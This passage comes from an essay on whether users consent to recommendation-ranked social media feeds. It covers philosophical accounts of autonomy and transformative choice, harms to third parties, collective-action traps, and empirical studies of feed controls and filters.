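But if the feed also changed her idea of a good evening, she would be approving of her taste by a standard that the feed had supplied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a general version of the problem, in which a hypnotist gives someone a complete set of matching first-order and higher-order desires. That person would pass Frankfurt's test.

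Higher-order desires aren't always the better guide. Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who was brought up to want to be obedient but strongly wants not to wash the dishes. Her reluctance seems more her own than her wish to be rid of it. A feed user who feels guilty about watching an hour of harmless videos could be in a similar position.

John Christman's account of autonomy looks at how a desire arose. Someone is autonomous with respect to a desire if she paid attention to how it developed and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* quotes a further condition that this lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection. In later work, Christman asks whether a person who reflected on a desire's history would feel alienated from the desire, which includes disliking the desire as well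 as judging it to be bad.

The platform has the records to test this. It could show Kerry, month by month, how many crime clips she saw, which videos she had finished just before the number rose, and which accounts she followed. She might be pleased by the growing share of furniture videos and dismayed by the crime clips. Her return to the feed would then count as a valid choice of the furniture videos but not of the crime clips.

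The test works for Kerry partly because she made her choice at 41, when she already had adult opinions to judge the changes by. It works less well for people whose judgement formed under the influence they are judging. Paul Benson raised this objection with the example of an eighteen-year-old student who does well at college but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had seen how they were shaping her. Similarly, a twenty-year-old who has used recommended feeds since childhood might inspect that whole history and object to none of it. Even if sincere, that endorsement would be weaker than Kerry's.

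### What a feed can teach people about themselves

The feed may have found something that was already in Kerry, whereas the worry so far has been that it put something there. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that recommender systems both help and hinder people in being authentic, which Brown defines as acting on desires one reflectively endorses and understanding oneself well enough to know which desires those are.

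Brown thinks feeds do badly on the first count because they learn from behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people want on reflection. For example, a video may seem to hold someone's attention for twelve seconds when they only stopped scrolling because their spouse started talking.

Brown describes how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist called "sapphic". If someone had a similar experience and later approved of her feed, it would be odd to discount her approval because the feed had changed her, since she would say that it had helped her notice who she was.

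The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who let an algorithm tell them about their own minds are no longer making up their minds themselves. Brown replies that the recommendations raised a question for House, and she settled it herself instead of taking them as the answer. This seems right, and it gives a way to distinguish helpful influence from unhelpful influence. House could check the suggestion against her own feelings. Kerry could have checked her fear against police figures, but nothing in the feed prompted her to question it.

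People can also draw the wrong lesson from a feed. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London who sees a lot of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and cuts down on contact with her relatives to correct this. But the system may be showing her the posts only because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Brown therefore wants users to get explanations of their recommendations that are detailed enough to be useful. "Users like you enjoyed this" wouldn't help Farah unless it specified whether "like you" meant people who behave as she does or people who live nearby. Brown acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to produce such explanations for the most complex systems.

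This is also a practical obstacle for Christman's test. Listing the clips Kerry watched is easy, but accurately explaining why the system chose them may not be.

### Which Kerry should decide?

When Kerry returned, she knew the feed better than when she first pressed the button, but the feed had influenced how she judged it. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* is about choices with this structure, such as whether to have a first child. Paul argues that nobody can know beforehand what parenthood will be like for them, and that having the child changes the values they later use to judge the choice.

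Opting in to a feed is a much smaller step than becoming a parent. Kerry had used ranked feeds before and, unlike a parent, she can go back by switching to the other tab. But the change in her values is similar in kind, and it came so gradually that there was never a point at which she could have decided whether to accept it.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* proposes that a person facing such a choice should give weight to the values of her past, present and future selves. Suppose that the earlier Kerry, shown a typical evening of her feed two years on, would have given it 3 out of 10 and an evening on the following feed 6. The present Kerry gives them 8 and 5. If w is the weight on her present values, and the earlier ones get the rest, then

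recommended feed = 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

following feed = 5w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − w

The recommended feed scores higher if w is more than one half. The sum makes the disagreement precise but doesn't resolve it, because we can't tell from Kerry's ratings what w should be, or whether a point meant the same to her two years ago as it does now. She could ask other long-time users whether they are glad they opted in, but the same doubt applies to their answers.

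Sun discusses two stories that help with the weighting. In the first, from Derek Parfit, a young socialist nobleman expects to inherit a fortune and to grow conservative with age. He signs a document giving the money to the peasants and makes his wife promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. When he does beg her, she has some reason to think that keeping her word is a duty to the man she married. Kerry left no such instructions, so it would be strange for anyone to enforce the wishes she had two years earlier over those she has now, while using the app.

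In the second story, Tom Dougherty changes the Sirens of Greek myth, whose song drove sailors mad. The song of his "Subtle Sirens" leaves Odysseus calm and rational but permanently changes his goals, so that he wants to spend his life listening. Dougherty thinks the crew must untie Odysseus from the mast if he orders them to, because otherwise they would be holding a rational man against his will.

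That seems right about the crew, but it leaves open whether the Sirens did anything wrong. A government is in roughly the same position as the crew. If Kerry calmly asks for the recommended feed, the government should let her have it, whatever influenced her request. The platform is closer to the Sirens, and the reasons for respecting her choice don't excuse whatever the platform did to bring it about.

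### "As judged by themselves"

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who with the economist Richard Thaler made nudges popular, holds that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard works well when people already know what they want, as when a satnav suggests a route to someone who has chosen a destination. In a 2018 exchange with the economist Robert Sugden, Sunstein accepted that it works less well when the nudge itself forms the preferences by which people later judge it. People might then be content with either of two outcomes, and the standard couldn't be used to choose between them. For these cases, Sunstein suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively.

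Kerry's return is one such case, so we can't use Sunstein's standard to determine whether her feed was good for her. Looking at what informed, active choosers prefer helps somewhat, but only if long use hasn't shaped their preferences too.

Sugden's deeper objection is that a planner who corrects people's mistakes by their own standards must assume that everyone has an inner rational self with settled preferences, hidden by errors and temptations. He sees no good evidence for such a self. At noon Kerry may want an early night, and at midnight she may want to watch clips, with no further fact about which she really wants. Sugden would judge institutions by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent or change over time.

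On that view, nobody needs to vet Kerry's return, because she could use either feed and chose the one she wanted. This is a strong argument against overriding her, but a platform can't use it to prove that its feed has done her good, because Sugden's point is that we should stop making that kind of judgement. The opportunity to choose also has to be real. If two years of recommendations have filled Kerry's following feed with the same accounts, she has fewer alternatives than she appears to have.

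### Music lessons make admirers too

A good music teacher changes what pupils enjoy, and the pupils are later glad of it. Someone who has studied string quartets for two years will probably rate them higher than before, and we don't usually dismiss that opinion just because the teacher helped form it. If anything, we trust it more than a beginner's. Chwang makes a similar point about families, where parents restrict children in ways the children later approve of, judging by values their parents taught them. A test that ruled out Kerry's approval of her feed just because the feed helped form it would also rule out most of what people value about their education.

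Several things might separate the teacher from the feed, and a cult is a useful comparison at the other extreme:

| | Music teacher | Recommended feed | Cult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the influence open? | Yes, the pupil came for it | Partly: users know that software picks posts, but not how it affects them | Usually not |
| What is the influence for? | A pupil who can hear and play more | Responses that are useful to the company | Loyalty |
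| How easy is it to leave? | Easy for adults, hard for schoolchildren | One tap, though the new follows remain | Very hard |
| Would the liking survive a full account of its causes? | Usually | For some posts and not others | Seldom |

The aim behind an influence can be a reason for suspicion, but it isn't enough to determine whether later approval counts as consent. Parents in a cult may sincerely want the best for their children, and a novelist who writes only for money can leave readers with a lifelong love of novels. Ease of leaving isn't enough either. Kerry can leave her feed far more easily than a child can leave school, yet most people trust what school does to children's tastes more than what feeds do to adults'. Being able to leave does make a return better evidence of approval, because someone who couldn't have stayed away would have come back whether or not they approved.

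Openness matters mainly because of the last row. A teacher can say "you will find this dull for a month, and then you will start to hear the second violin" without spoiling the effect. A company would be less comfortable telling Kerry that she will find these clips alarming and will then want more of them because she is alarmed. If an influence works just as well on people who have been told accurately how it works, they can take it into account and still agree.

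The best of the four tests is therefore whether approval survives a full account, although this test has the weakness that Benson found in Christman's. A person might approve of the whole story only because the influence also formed her judgement. This is less of a problem in education, because good teaching equips pupils to find fault with the teaching itself. After two years, the pupil may be able to hear that her teacher plays badly. Kerry has learned from long use of her feed that finishing a video brings more like it, but she has had no practice in noticing what the feed leaves out.

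The test gives a mixed result when applied to her return. She could learn exactly how her interest in upholstery developed and still enjoy it, and the same is probably true of the short clips. She would probably lose interest in news of break-ins if she saw the police figures and a list of the videos that started that interest. She returned to all three with one tap, which the platform recorded as a single choice.

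## Can one user accept harms that fall on others?

Suppose Kerry had read a full account of how the ranking works, tried both feeds and chosen the recommended one again, so that her consent was as good as consent can be. The councillor in the false clip, who had not agreed to anything, would still have received a week of threats.

Consent waives only the claims of the person who gives it, so Kerry can let the children next door play in her own garden but not in anyone else's. Lovato, Allard and colleagues (2020), in *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent*, argue that individual consent works best between two separate parties whose dealings affect nobody else, which is seldom true on a social network. They are writing about personal data, where someone who gives an app access to her profile can expose her friends' information too. *Improving Privacy Protection in the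 area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) adds that firms can take what they learn from people who agreed to tracking and apply it to people who refused.

### Who bears which harm

The harms of a feed fall on several groups of people, and Kerry's yes can cover only those in the top row:

| Who bears the harm | Example | Does this person have a claim against anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Kerry's lost evenings | Only for harms she didn't accept |
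| People targeted by posts the feed amplifies | The councillor, or a woman who receives abuse | Often |
| People near the user | A friend who stays off the app and can't follow the talk at lunch | Usually not |
| The public | Angrier politics, false beliefs about crime | Seldom as individuals, though voters can demand rules |

This doesn't mean a platform needs everyone's consent, since most choices affect people who never agreed to them. A family that moves to Geelong adds to the traffic, and a good new café takes customers from the old one. In Feinberg's terms, the other drivers and the old café are set back but not wronged, because nobody has a right to empty roads or loyal customers. The friend at lunch is in the same position. People outside the app can also benefit without being asked, as the upholsterer did when Kerry found the business through her feed.

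The councillor's case is different, because people do have rights against false accusations and threats. Most of the blame belongs to whoever made the clip and whoever sent the threats, and Kerry deserves some for sharing it unchecked. Whether the platform also wronged the councillor depends on its own duties, and it can't defend itself by pointing out that Kerry chose her feed.

### How ranking reaches people who turned it off

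Suppose Kerry's cousin Dan uses the following feed and follows Kerry. When she shares a clip that the algorithm found for her, it appears in his feed too. Such indirect effects can be larger than direct ones. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an American experiment in which Facebook users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. This produced about 60,000 extra votes among those users and another 280,000 through their friends. The experiment tested a message about voting rather than a ranking, but posts pass between friends in much the same way.

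Ranking can also change what people post. In 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed to encourage what it called meaningful interactions. Its internal points system gave a like 1 point and a significant comment 30. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, an investigation based on internal documents, report that the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". According to Facebook's researchers, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

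These are people's own explanations of their behaviour, and those who run attack adverts have a motive to blame an algorithm for them. BuzzFeed also depended on Facebook for traffic. But these people complained to Facebook privately, years before the documents leaked, and Facebook's data scientists took the complaints seriously. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, but the ranking could still have made some of them worse.

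Creators may respond to what they believe about an algorithm even if they are wrong. Some creators interviewed for *The Pin of Shame* (2025) pinned abusive comments to the top of their pages, partly because they hoped the argument would bring them a bigger audience. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites earlier research in which creators who thought ranking favoured provocative posts changed what they made.

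A calculation with invented numbers shows why this affects Dan. Out of every 100 people a creator could reach, a calm video gets 10 viewers on either feed. An angry version gets 16 on the recommended feed but only 6 on the following feed, where more people scroll past it. If a share s of the audience uses the recommended feed, then

viewers of the angry version = 16s + 6(1 − s) = 6 + 10s

which is more than 10 once s passes 40%. If 60% of the audience uses recommendations, the creator makes the angry version, and Dan gets it as well, although users of his feed would rather have had the calm one.

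Dan's own choice of feed has no noticeable effect on s, but a default can change many people's feeds at once. In the earlier example, changing the default cut the recommended feed's share of users from 76% to 30%. The same drop here would make the calm video worth producing again, even for viewers who still used recommendations.

The effect on creators can also be good. In the economic model in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a platform can direct viewers to videos that are hardly worth their time, and those viewers' attention encourages creators to make better videos that other viewers value. Dan may enjoy a long series on chair restoration that exists only because the algorithm brought it an audience.

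### Does hostility spread?

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, the economists Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested whether hostile posts make readers more hostile. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension, which for half of them hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Text counted as toxic if, by a software estimate, at least three in ten people would call it rude or disrespectful. The extension hid about 7% of posts and comments.

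People who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds wrote posts that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. So if a ranking shows Kerry more abuse, she may write more of it, and Dan may then read hers. The same people spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer adverts there, while their time on other, unfiltered sites rose by 22%. A platform that cleaned up its feed could therefore lose money to rivals that didn't. Part of the harm from the extra engagement falls on the people whom toxic posts insult, and the platform has little commercial reason to take that harm into account.

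An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller platform where outsiders can build feeds, gives reason for caution about assuming that a user's feed changes what they post. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. An engagement-based feed showed users about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one before the election and nearly 80% more after it, but didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. In *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, which used a simulated platform, engagement-based ranking made people overestimate how normal moralised, emotional political posts were, and this was linked to a greater intention to write them. People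 may not act on that intention, or eight weeks may have been too short for their behaviour to change.

The hiding experiment also made a bigger change, cutting the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. Affecting what readers write may require a change of that size. Neither field experiment could test the effect on professional creators, who had no reason to change their posts for a few hundred readers with altered feeds.

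A larger and longer test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tried five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Most of the rankings favoured posts that might appeal across party lines, and one added reliable news. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two American parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce use. Stray and colleagues plausibly expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, partly because creators would adapt, but nobody has tested this.

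Hiding toxic posts may help the people they attack but harm the people who would have read them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts from some of 664 users and found that their symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations. Hiding the same amount of other content had no such effect. Users who had toxic posts hidden from them also reported more loneliness, perhaps because many of the posts came from people they knew or from their own political side.

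This is one fairly small study with a surprising result. The researchers don't conclude that platforms should leave abuse up, and they cite strong evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crime offline. They suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to read them. Labels would help a reader who finds the posts upsetting, but they would do much less for the councillor, who is harmed when other people choose to read the accusation and believe it.

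### The price of leaving alone

The friend who can't follow the conversation at lunch may eventually join the app, even if she would prefer that nobody used it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this position is in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students.

Students who used TikTok or Instagram first said how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. A computer would then pick an amount at random, and a selected student who had asked for less would get the computer's amount for deactivating. Asking for more than they needed therefore couldn't raise students' payment, but it could lose them a deal they wanted.

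The students next considered a large-scale study in which researchers would also offer all the other participating students at their university money to leave the platform. Finally, they imagined that one randomly chosen student could switch off every participant's account, including that student's own. Some preferred this to being paid to keep things as they were, and the amount they would give up showed how much they wanted everyone to leave.

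| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if others are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

To see how this can happen, take the TikTok averages and count a campus without TikTok as zero. The average user would pay $24 to get there, so her present position is worth −$24. She would need $55 to leave alone, so leaving alone would put her at −24 − 55 = −$79. If the others had left, she would still need about $39 to leave, so being on TikTok without them is worth about $39 to her:

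| | The other students use TikTok | The other students have left |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −$24 | $39 |
| She leaves | −$79 | $0 |

She is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, by $55 if they use it and by $39 if they don't. The same is true of each of them, so they all use it and each gets −$24, when each would have had zero if nobody used it. Nobody in this example is misled, impulsive or stuck with a default. The table is rough, because it treats averages as one person's values and assumes that everyone asked to leave would do so. But it shows why the $55 doesn't measure whether TikTok is good for her. Much of that sum is the cost of being left out, which exists only because the others use TikTok.

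Whether most people are worse off depends on the platform and on how researchers ask. Judging by the payments, a majority of TikTok users were worse off, but not a majority of Instagram users. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked whether users would rather live in a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes, which reversed the order. A world without TikTok is a bigger change than four weeks without it on campus, which may explain part of the difference. As a check on the method, the researchers also asked about map apps, which people wanted to keep for themselves and for everyone.

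The samples were small, at 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, and about half of those who started the survey declined to take part in the deactivation study. Those who declined probably valued the platforms more than those who took part. The mass deactivation never happened, because the researchers would have carried it out only after recruiting two-thirds of a university's students. Participants in the Instagram survey gave this a 45% chance on average, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach may have come close to deception.

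The experiment was about leaving a platform and didn't measure what people would pay to change feeds. Someone who switches to the following feed still sees her friends' posts, so she should have much less fear of missing out. But creators' incentives could produce a similar trap. Suppose the recommended feed is always worth 2 points more to a user than the following feed, but when most people use it, creators change what they make and both feeds lose 3 points. Each user would do best to choose the recommended feed, but if everyone did, each would be a point worse off than if everyone had chosen the following feed.

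An opt-in screen, however clear, can't get people out of such a trap. Kerry chooses only her own feed while everyone else keeps theirs, which resembles deciding whether to quit TikTok when nobody else is quitting. She might sincerely choose recommendations and still prefer that nobody had them. The platform would record only her choice of recommendations.

### Agreeing to leave together

Lovato and colleagues propose "distributed consent", in which people make their consent conditional on that of their connections. They simulated it for data sharing and found that even low take-up could protect sizeable parts of a network. Students in a university year group could do something similar with feeds, each promising to switch if 70% of the others did.

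A promise like this may not hold. In the table, a student whose friends have all left gains $39 by going back, and Bursztyn and colleagues warn that coordinating people may not be enough. To deal with this, their planned mass deactivation would end for everyone if the student who had chosen it started using the platform again. Some of the researchers have since founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in this solution. An agreement among users also covers only the people who join it, and the councillor isn't one of them.

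### How large is the harm to the public?

It is reasonable to ask for evidence that a problem is large before imposing a rule on everybody. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that public debate exaggerates how much problematic content the average person sees, how much algorithms are to blame for it and how much social media causes wider problems such as polarisation. The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment found no clear political effects, which fits this view.

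Critics dispute how much that experiment shows. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, so the experiment didn't compare the chronological feed with Facebook's normal one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object more generally that researchers can't find a feed's effect on a society by changing it for scattered individuals, because those individuals still live among people whose feeds haven't changed. They add that taking a feed away from long-standing users may not undo the effects it has already had.

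These objections show that the effect could be larger than experiments suggest, but they don't show that it is. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that interactions between people can also dampen or reverse an effect. The evidence of harm to people whom posts target doesn't depend on how large the wider effect is. For example, posts could make a councillor afraid to answer the door without making the town more polarised.

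### Lawful posts

Much of what a ranking amplifies is lawful, including a good deal of misogyny and nearly all political anger. A defender of the feed can argue that if Kerry may read a post and its writer may publish it, nobody else has standing to object when software shows Kerry the post.

This is a good argument against removing the post but a weaker defence of the ranking, because a right to publish doesn't include a right to be first in Kerry's feed. Something has to come first, and if the company gives replies less weight, the writer can still publish and followers can still read the post. But a government that decides which lawful opinions rank lower can do much of what a censor does. Rules about the signals a ranking uses, such as replies, are therefore less dangerous than rules about the views people express, though they may still affect some political groups more than others.

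### Can a vote stand in for consent?

Australia's Parliament made a collective decision to let each user choose a feed. It could instead limit what rankings may do in every feed. No single user can settle what a ranking optimises, whose interests it serves or what effects it has at scale, which are the things that matter, as Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) argue in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*.

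A vote for such a limit wouldn't mean that everyone had consented to the remaining risk, because some people would have voted against it or not voted at all. But democracies regularly decide how much risk people may impose on each other. A pedestrian who thinks the speed limit is too high still has to live with it, and most people find that acceptable because pedestrians had the same vote as drivers and can campaign to change the law. A democratic decision is probably the best available substitute for consent when harms are spread across the public and no individual has much of a claim to waive.

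Even if nine in ten voters enjoyed clips like the one Kerry shared, they couldn't waive the councillor's rights against false accusations and threats. A majority also has to consider the people who would lose out under its rule. Even on TikTok, four users in ten would not have paid for everyone to leave, and many people get real pleasure or customers from recommendations. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief on their experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues doubt for this reason that broad restrictions on adults make sense. They prefer narrower measures against features that make staying away harder, such as TikTok's practice of hiding comments from people without an account, or notifications designed to make people fear missing out.

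Opinion polls cannot replace such a decision. Channel 4 News reports that in a survey for Teach Us Consent, 88.5% of British adults were worried about algorithms promoting hostility towards women, but people who share that worry can still disagree about every possible rule. Feeds may also have partly shaped voters' views, which is a reason to make any rule easy to revise.

The electorate will also leave out some of the people affected. A 16-year-old in Geelong can choose a feed but can't vote, and a ranking set in one country changes what people write in another. The Polish parties that turned negative were responding to an American company's decision, in which neither Polish users nor the Polish parliament had a say. Without a public rule, a company still sets the weights for everyone, including people who have never opened its app.

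## Would finer controls make the choice mean more?

The Australian scheme gives Kerry one switch with two positions, and the platform defines both. Angus and colleagues call this a limited form of agency. They point out that a following feed still applies rules about which posts to include and in what order. Every platform also has to detect spam and place adverts, so nobody can turn "the algorithm" off entirely. Their concern is what the ranking is designed to achieve, so they suggest feeds that put a user's favourite accounts first or let her adjust those aims directly.

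They give YouTube as an example of a ranking with a different aim. With advice from outside experts, it spreads out videos that are harmless one at a time but may be harmful in bulk, such as make-up videos in a girl's feed. A chronological feed can't do this, so if most of the accounts she follows post about make-up, she gets all of those posts.

Kerry wants the upholsterers without the crime clips, and neither tab offers that. If she could ask for such a feed and get it, she would be consenting to something much closer to what she had in mind. But the controls would have to work, and she would have to use them.

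### The "Not interested" button

TikTok lets users reject a single video, but the button is hidden in the Share menu or behind a long press. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the button with automated accounts. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on that topic among the next 200 in its feed. Cooking soon filled 44.5% of one feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The researchers then copied the viewing history onto new accounts, so that accounts with the same past could behave differently.

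In an initial test on cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it. Skipping the videos cut this to 16%, and pressing "Not interested" cut it to 4.75%, about the level for an account with no history. Fifteen longer runs gave more mixed results. In their last phase, some accounts went back to watching the topic. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when such an account got significantly more of the topic than one that kept rejecting it:

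| Number of runs, out of five per topic | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" worked better than skipping | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Relapse after skipping | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Relapse after "Not interested" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

It is sometimes reasonable for a recommender to bring back a topic the user rejected, since a person who starts watching cookery videos again may have changed her mind. But if Kerry rejected cancer videos all week and then watched several out of fear one night, the recommender might well start showing her those again too.

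The automated accounts rejected videos more persistently than most people would, and they had no new interest that might have displaced the old one. Kaplan and colleagues note that a statistically clear reduction can still disappoint the user. Even so, Kaplan told Northeastern Global News (2026) that using the button is generally better than swiping past a video.

Other designs would let users adjust more than single videos. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes settings that control how much searches, location or friends' activity affect recommendations, and a diary that shows users how their actions have changed their feeds. In interviews, 19 people said these features helped them understand and influence recommendations. But they were using a mock-up, so we can't tell from the study whether the settings would improve a real feed.

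People can also like a control that does nothing. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed everyone the same posts from a fictional platform and offered half of them a filter for toxic political content. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, but people who chose it rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who weren't offered it. A platform could therefore gain goodwill by adding a filter, even if it doesn't change the feed.

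### Ranking by what people say

A platform can also ask users what they think of posts and use the answers in its ranking. Since it can't ask about every post, it surveys some users, trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, and adds the prediction to each post's score.

In the invented example near the start, a cousin's photo scored 0.60 and an angry clip 1.25. Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance that the user would call the photo worth her time, and a 20% chance for the clip. If the company gives these predictions a weight of w, then

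photo = 0.60 + 0.70w

clip = 1.25 + 0.20w

The photo ranks first only if w is above 1.3. With w at 1, the company could truthfully advertise that it takes users' opinions into account, and the clip would still come first.

Each user can answer only a few survey questions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large Chinese short-video platform where a typical feed contains about 400 videos a day. A user who answered one question a week would rate 52 videos out of roughly 146,000 a year, so the predictions for her would rest almost entirely on other people's answers. Surveys are therefore a better guide to what most users value than to what any one user has agreed to.

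Behaviour arguably belongs in the formula too. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray, one of the researchers behind the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, argued that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. That is true up to a point, but in the two-system model, Kerry kept returning until the feed had lost nearly all its value to her.

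### Rankings from outside the platform

Bluesky lets users pin feeds that other people have built, each with its own ranking. WeRSM's *Your Social Feed Is Becoming Something You Can Negotiate* contrasts this with Threads, Instagram and TikTok, which accept more instructions from users but keep control of the ranking. Pinning a ready-made feed is easy, and it frees Kerry from depending on one company's aims. But a stranger chose the rules for that feed, and Kerry may know no more about them than about the platform's.

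Middleware is third-party software that reorders or filters a platform's posts for the user. Researchers have built simple versions as browser extensions. As *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains, an extension can hold back a post, count how far the user has scrolled, and insert the post perhaps 100 places lower. No post is removed, so this method may be more acceptable to people who dislike content moderation.

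The experiment that re-ranked hostile political posts on X before the 2024 election used this method. According to ScienceBlog, the extension pushed down about 85 posts per person per day. TechRepublic's *New Algorithmic Tool Shows Social Media Polarization Isn’t Inevitable* reported that people in that group also felt less angry and less sad.

A filter might also change what the platform recommends, because it changes what the user watches. *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, 2026) tested this on YouTube with 1,000 automated browsers in each of 18 conditions. The browsers started with viewing histories in which none, a quarter or half of the videos were harmful, meaning hateful, sexual or physically dangerous. In each of 30 rounds, every browser picked a video from its recommendations, favouring those near the top. Some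 browsers got the list unchanged. For others, software moved harmful videos to the bottom or replaced them with random harmless ones.

By the end, harmful videos made up 4.16% of what YouTube recommended to the filtered browsers and 4.70% of what it recommended to the rest. Both figures describe YouTube's list before any filtering, so a person using the filter would see a smaller share of harmful videos than 4.16%. The effect was clearest on the home page. Among browsers with no harmful history, the harmful share there rose by 2.5 percentage points without a filter and by 0.8 points when the software moved harmful videos down.

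The filter therefore protects users mainly by rearranging the list they see, and only slightly by changing what YouTube recommends. Li and colleagues also found no significant effect on any single kind of harm. Real people might also scroll down to find the videos that the filter had moved.

### Telling the feed what you want

A user could instead describe the feed she wants in her own words. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that does this for YouTube Shorts. The user enters a topic and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the topic into a list of the kinds of video it covers, and the extension compares each upcoming video with the list. It removes videos the user wants to avoid. If too few wanted videos appear, it searches for some and simulates watching and liking them in a background tab, so that YouTube will recommend more. It can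 also insert them directly into the feed.

Compass also prompts people while they scroll to say whether a video fits a preference when the match is uncertain. If someone dislikes a video after watching several of the same kind, it may suggest a new preference to avoid that kind. It also occasionally summarises what the person has been watching.

The researchers compared Compass with a version that had only a settings page, where people had to remember to update their preferences and press a button to realign the feed. Fifteen people used one or the other over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions:

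| Average per person | Compass (8 people) | Settings page only (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of watched videos matching a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Ease-of-use score, out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

The 0.14 comes from a single change by one person. People who had only the settings page pressed the realignment button fewer than twice each on average, and one forgot that the system existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". Compass searched and liked content in the background without being told to, and Barua and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in people's feeds to this.

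This is a promising result from a very small study. The participants, nearly all aged 18 to 24, came through personal contacts and received $80 each. Software classified videos by whether they matched the participants' wishes. Compass users felt more in control. They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, and saw a smaller share of unwanted videos, but these three differences could be due to chance.

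Participants mostly wrote down topics, such as the Champions League, and seldom mentioned pace or compulsive use. Compass also suggests preferences based on what people have been watching. If Kerry had been watching crime clips for months, it might suggest a preference for more local crime news. A habit the feed had encouraged could then become a written instruction.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

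Well-meant changes to a feed can backfire, as Luo and colleagues found on the Chinese platform. In spring 2022, the platform recorded short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to bed. For a week, the system ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group, and each person got at most one boosted reminder.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people in the reminder group with 100,000 others. The reminder group used the app 14.75% more in the small hours that week, and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Luo and colleagues think that people's reactions to the celebrities gave the system new information about their tastes. It then recommended more games, anime and celebrity videos, and people watched a larger share of what it offered.

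The effect is surprisingly large, since only about 18% of the group received a reminder. The researchers can't rule out that the clips also worked as advertising for the platform. But the assignment was random and the sample was large, so it is hard to dismiss the finding that the campaign increased the use it was meant to reduce.

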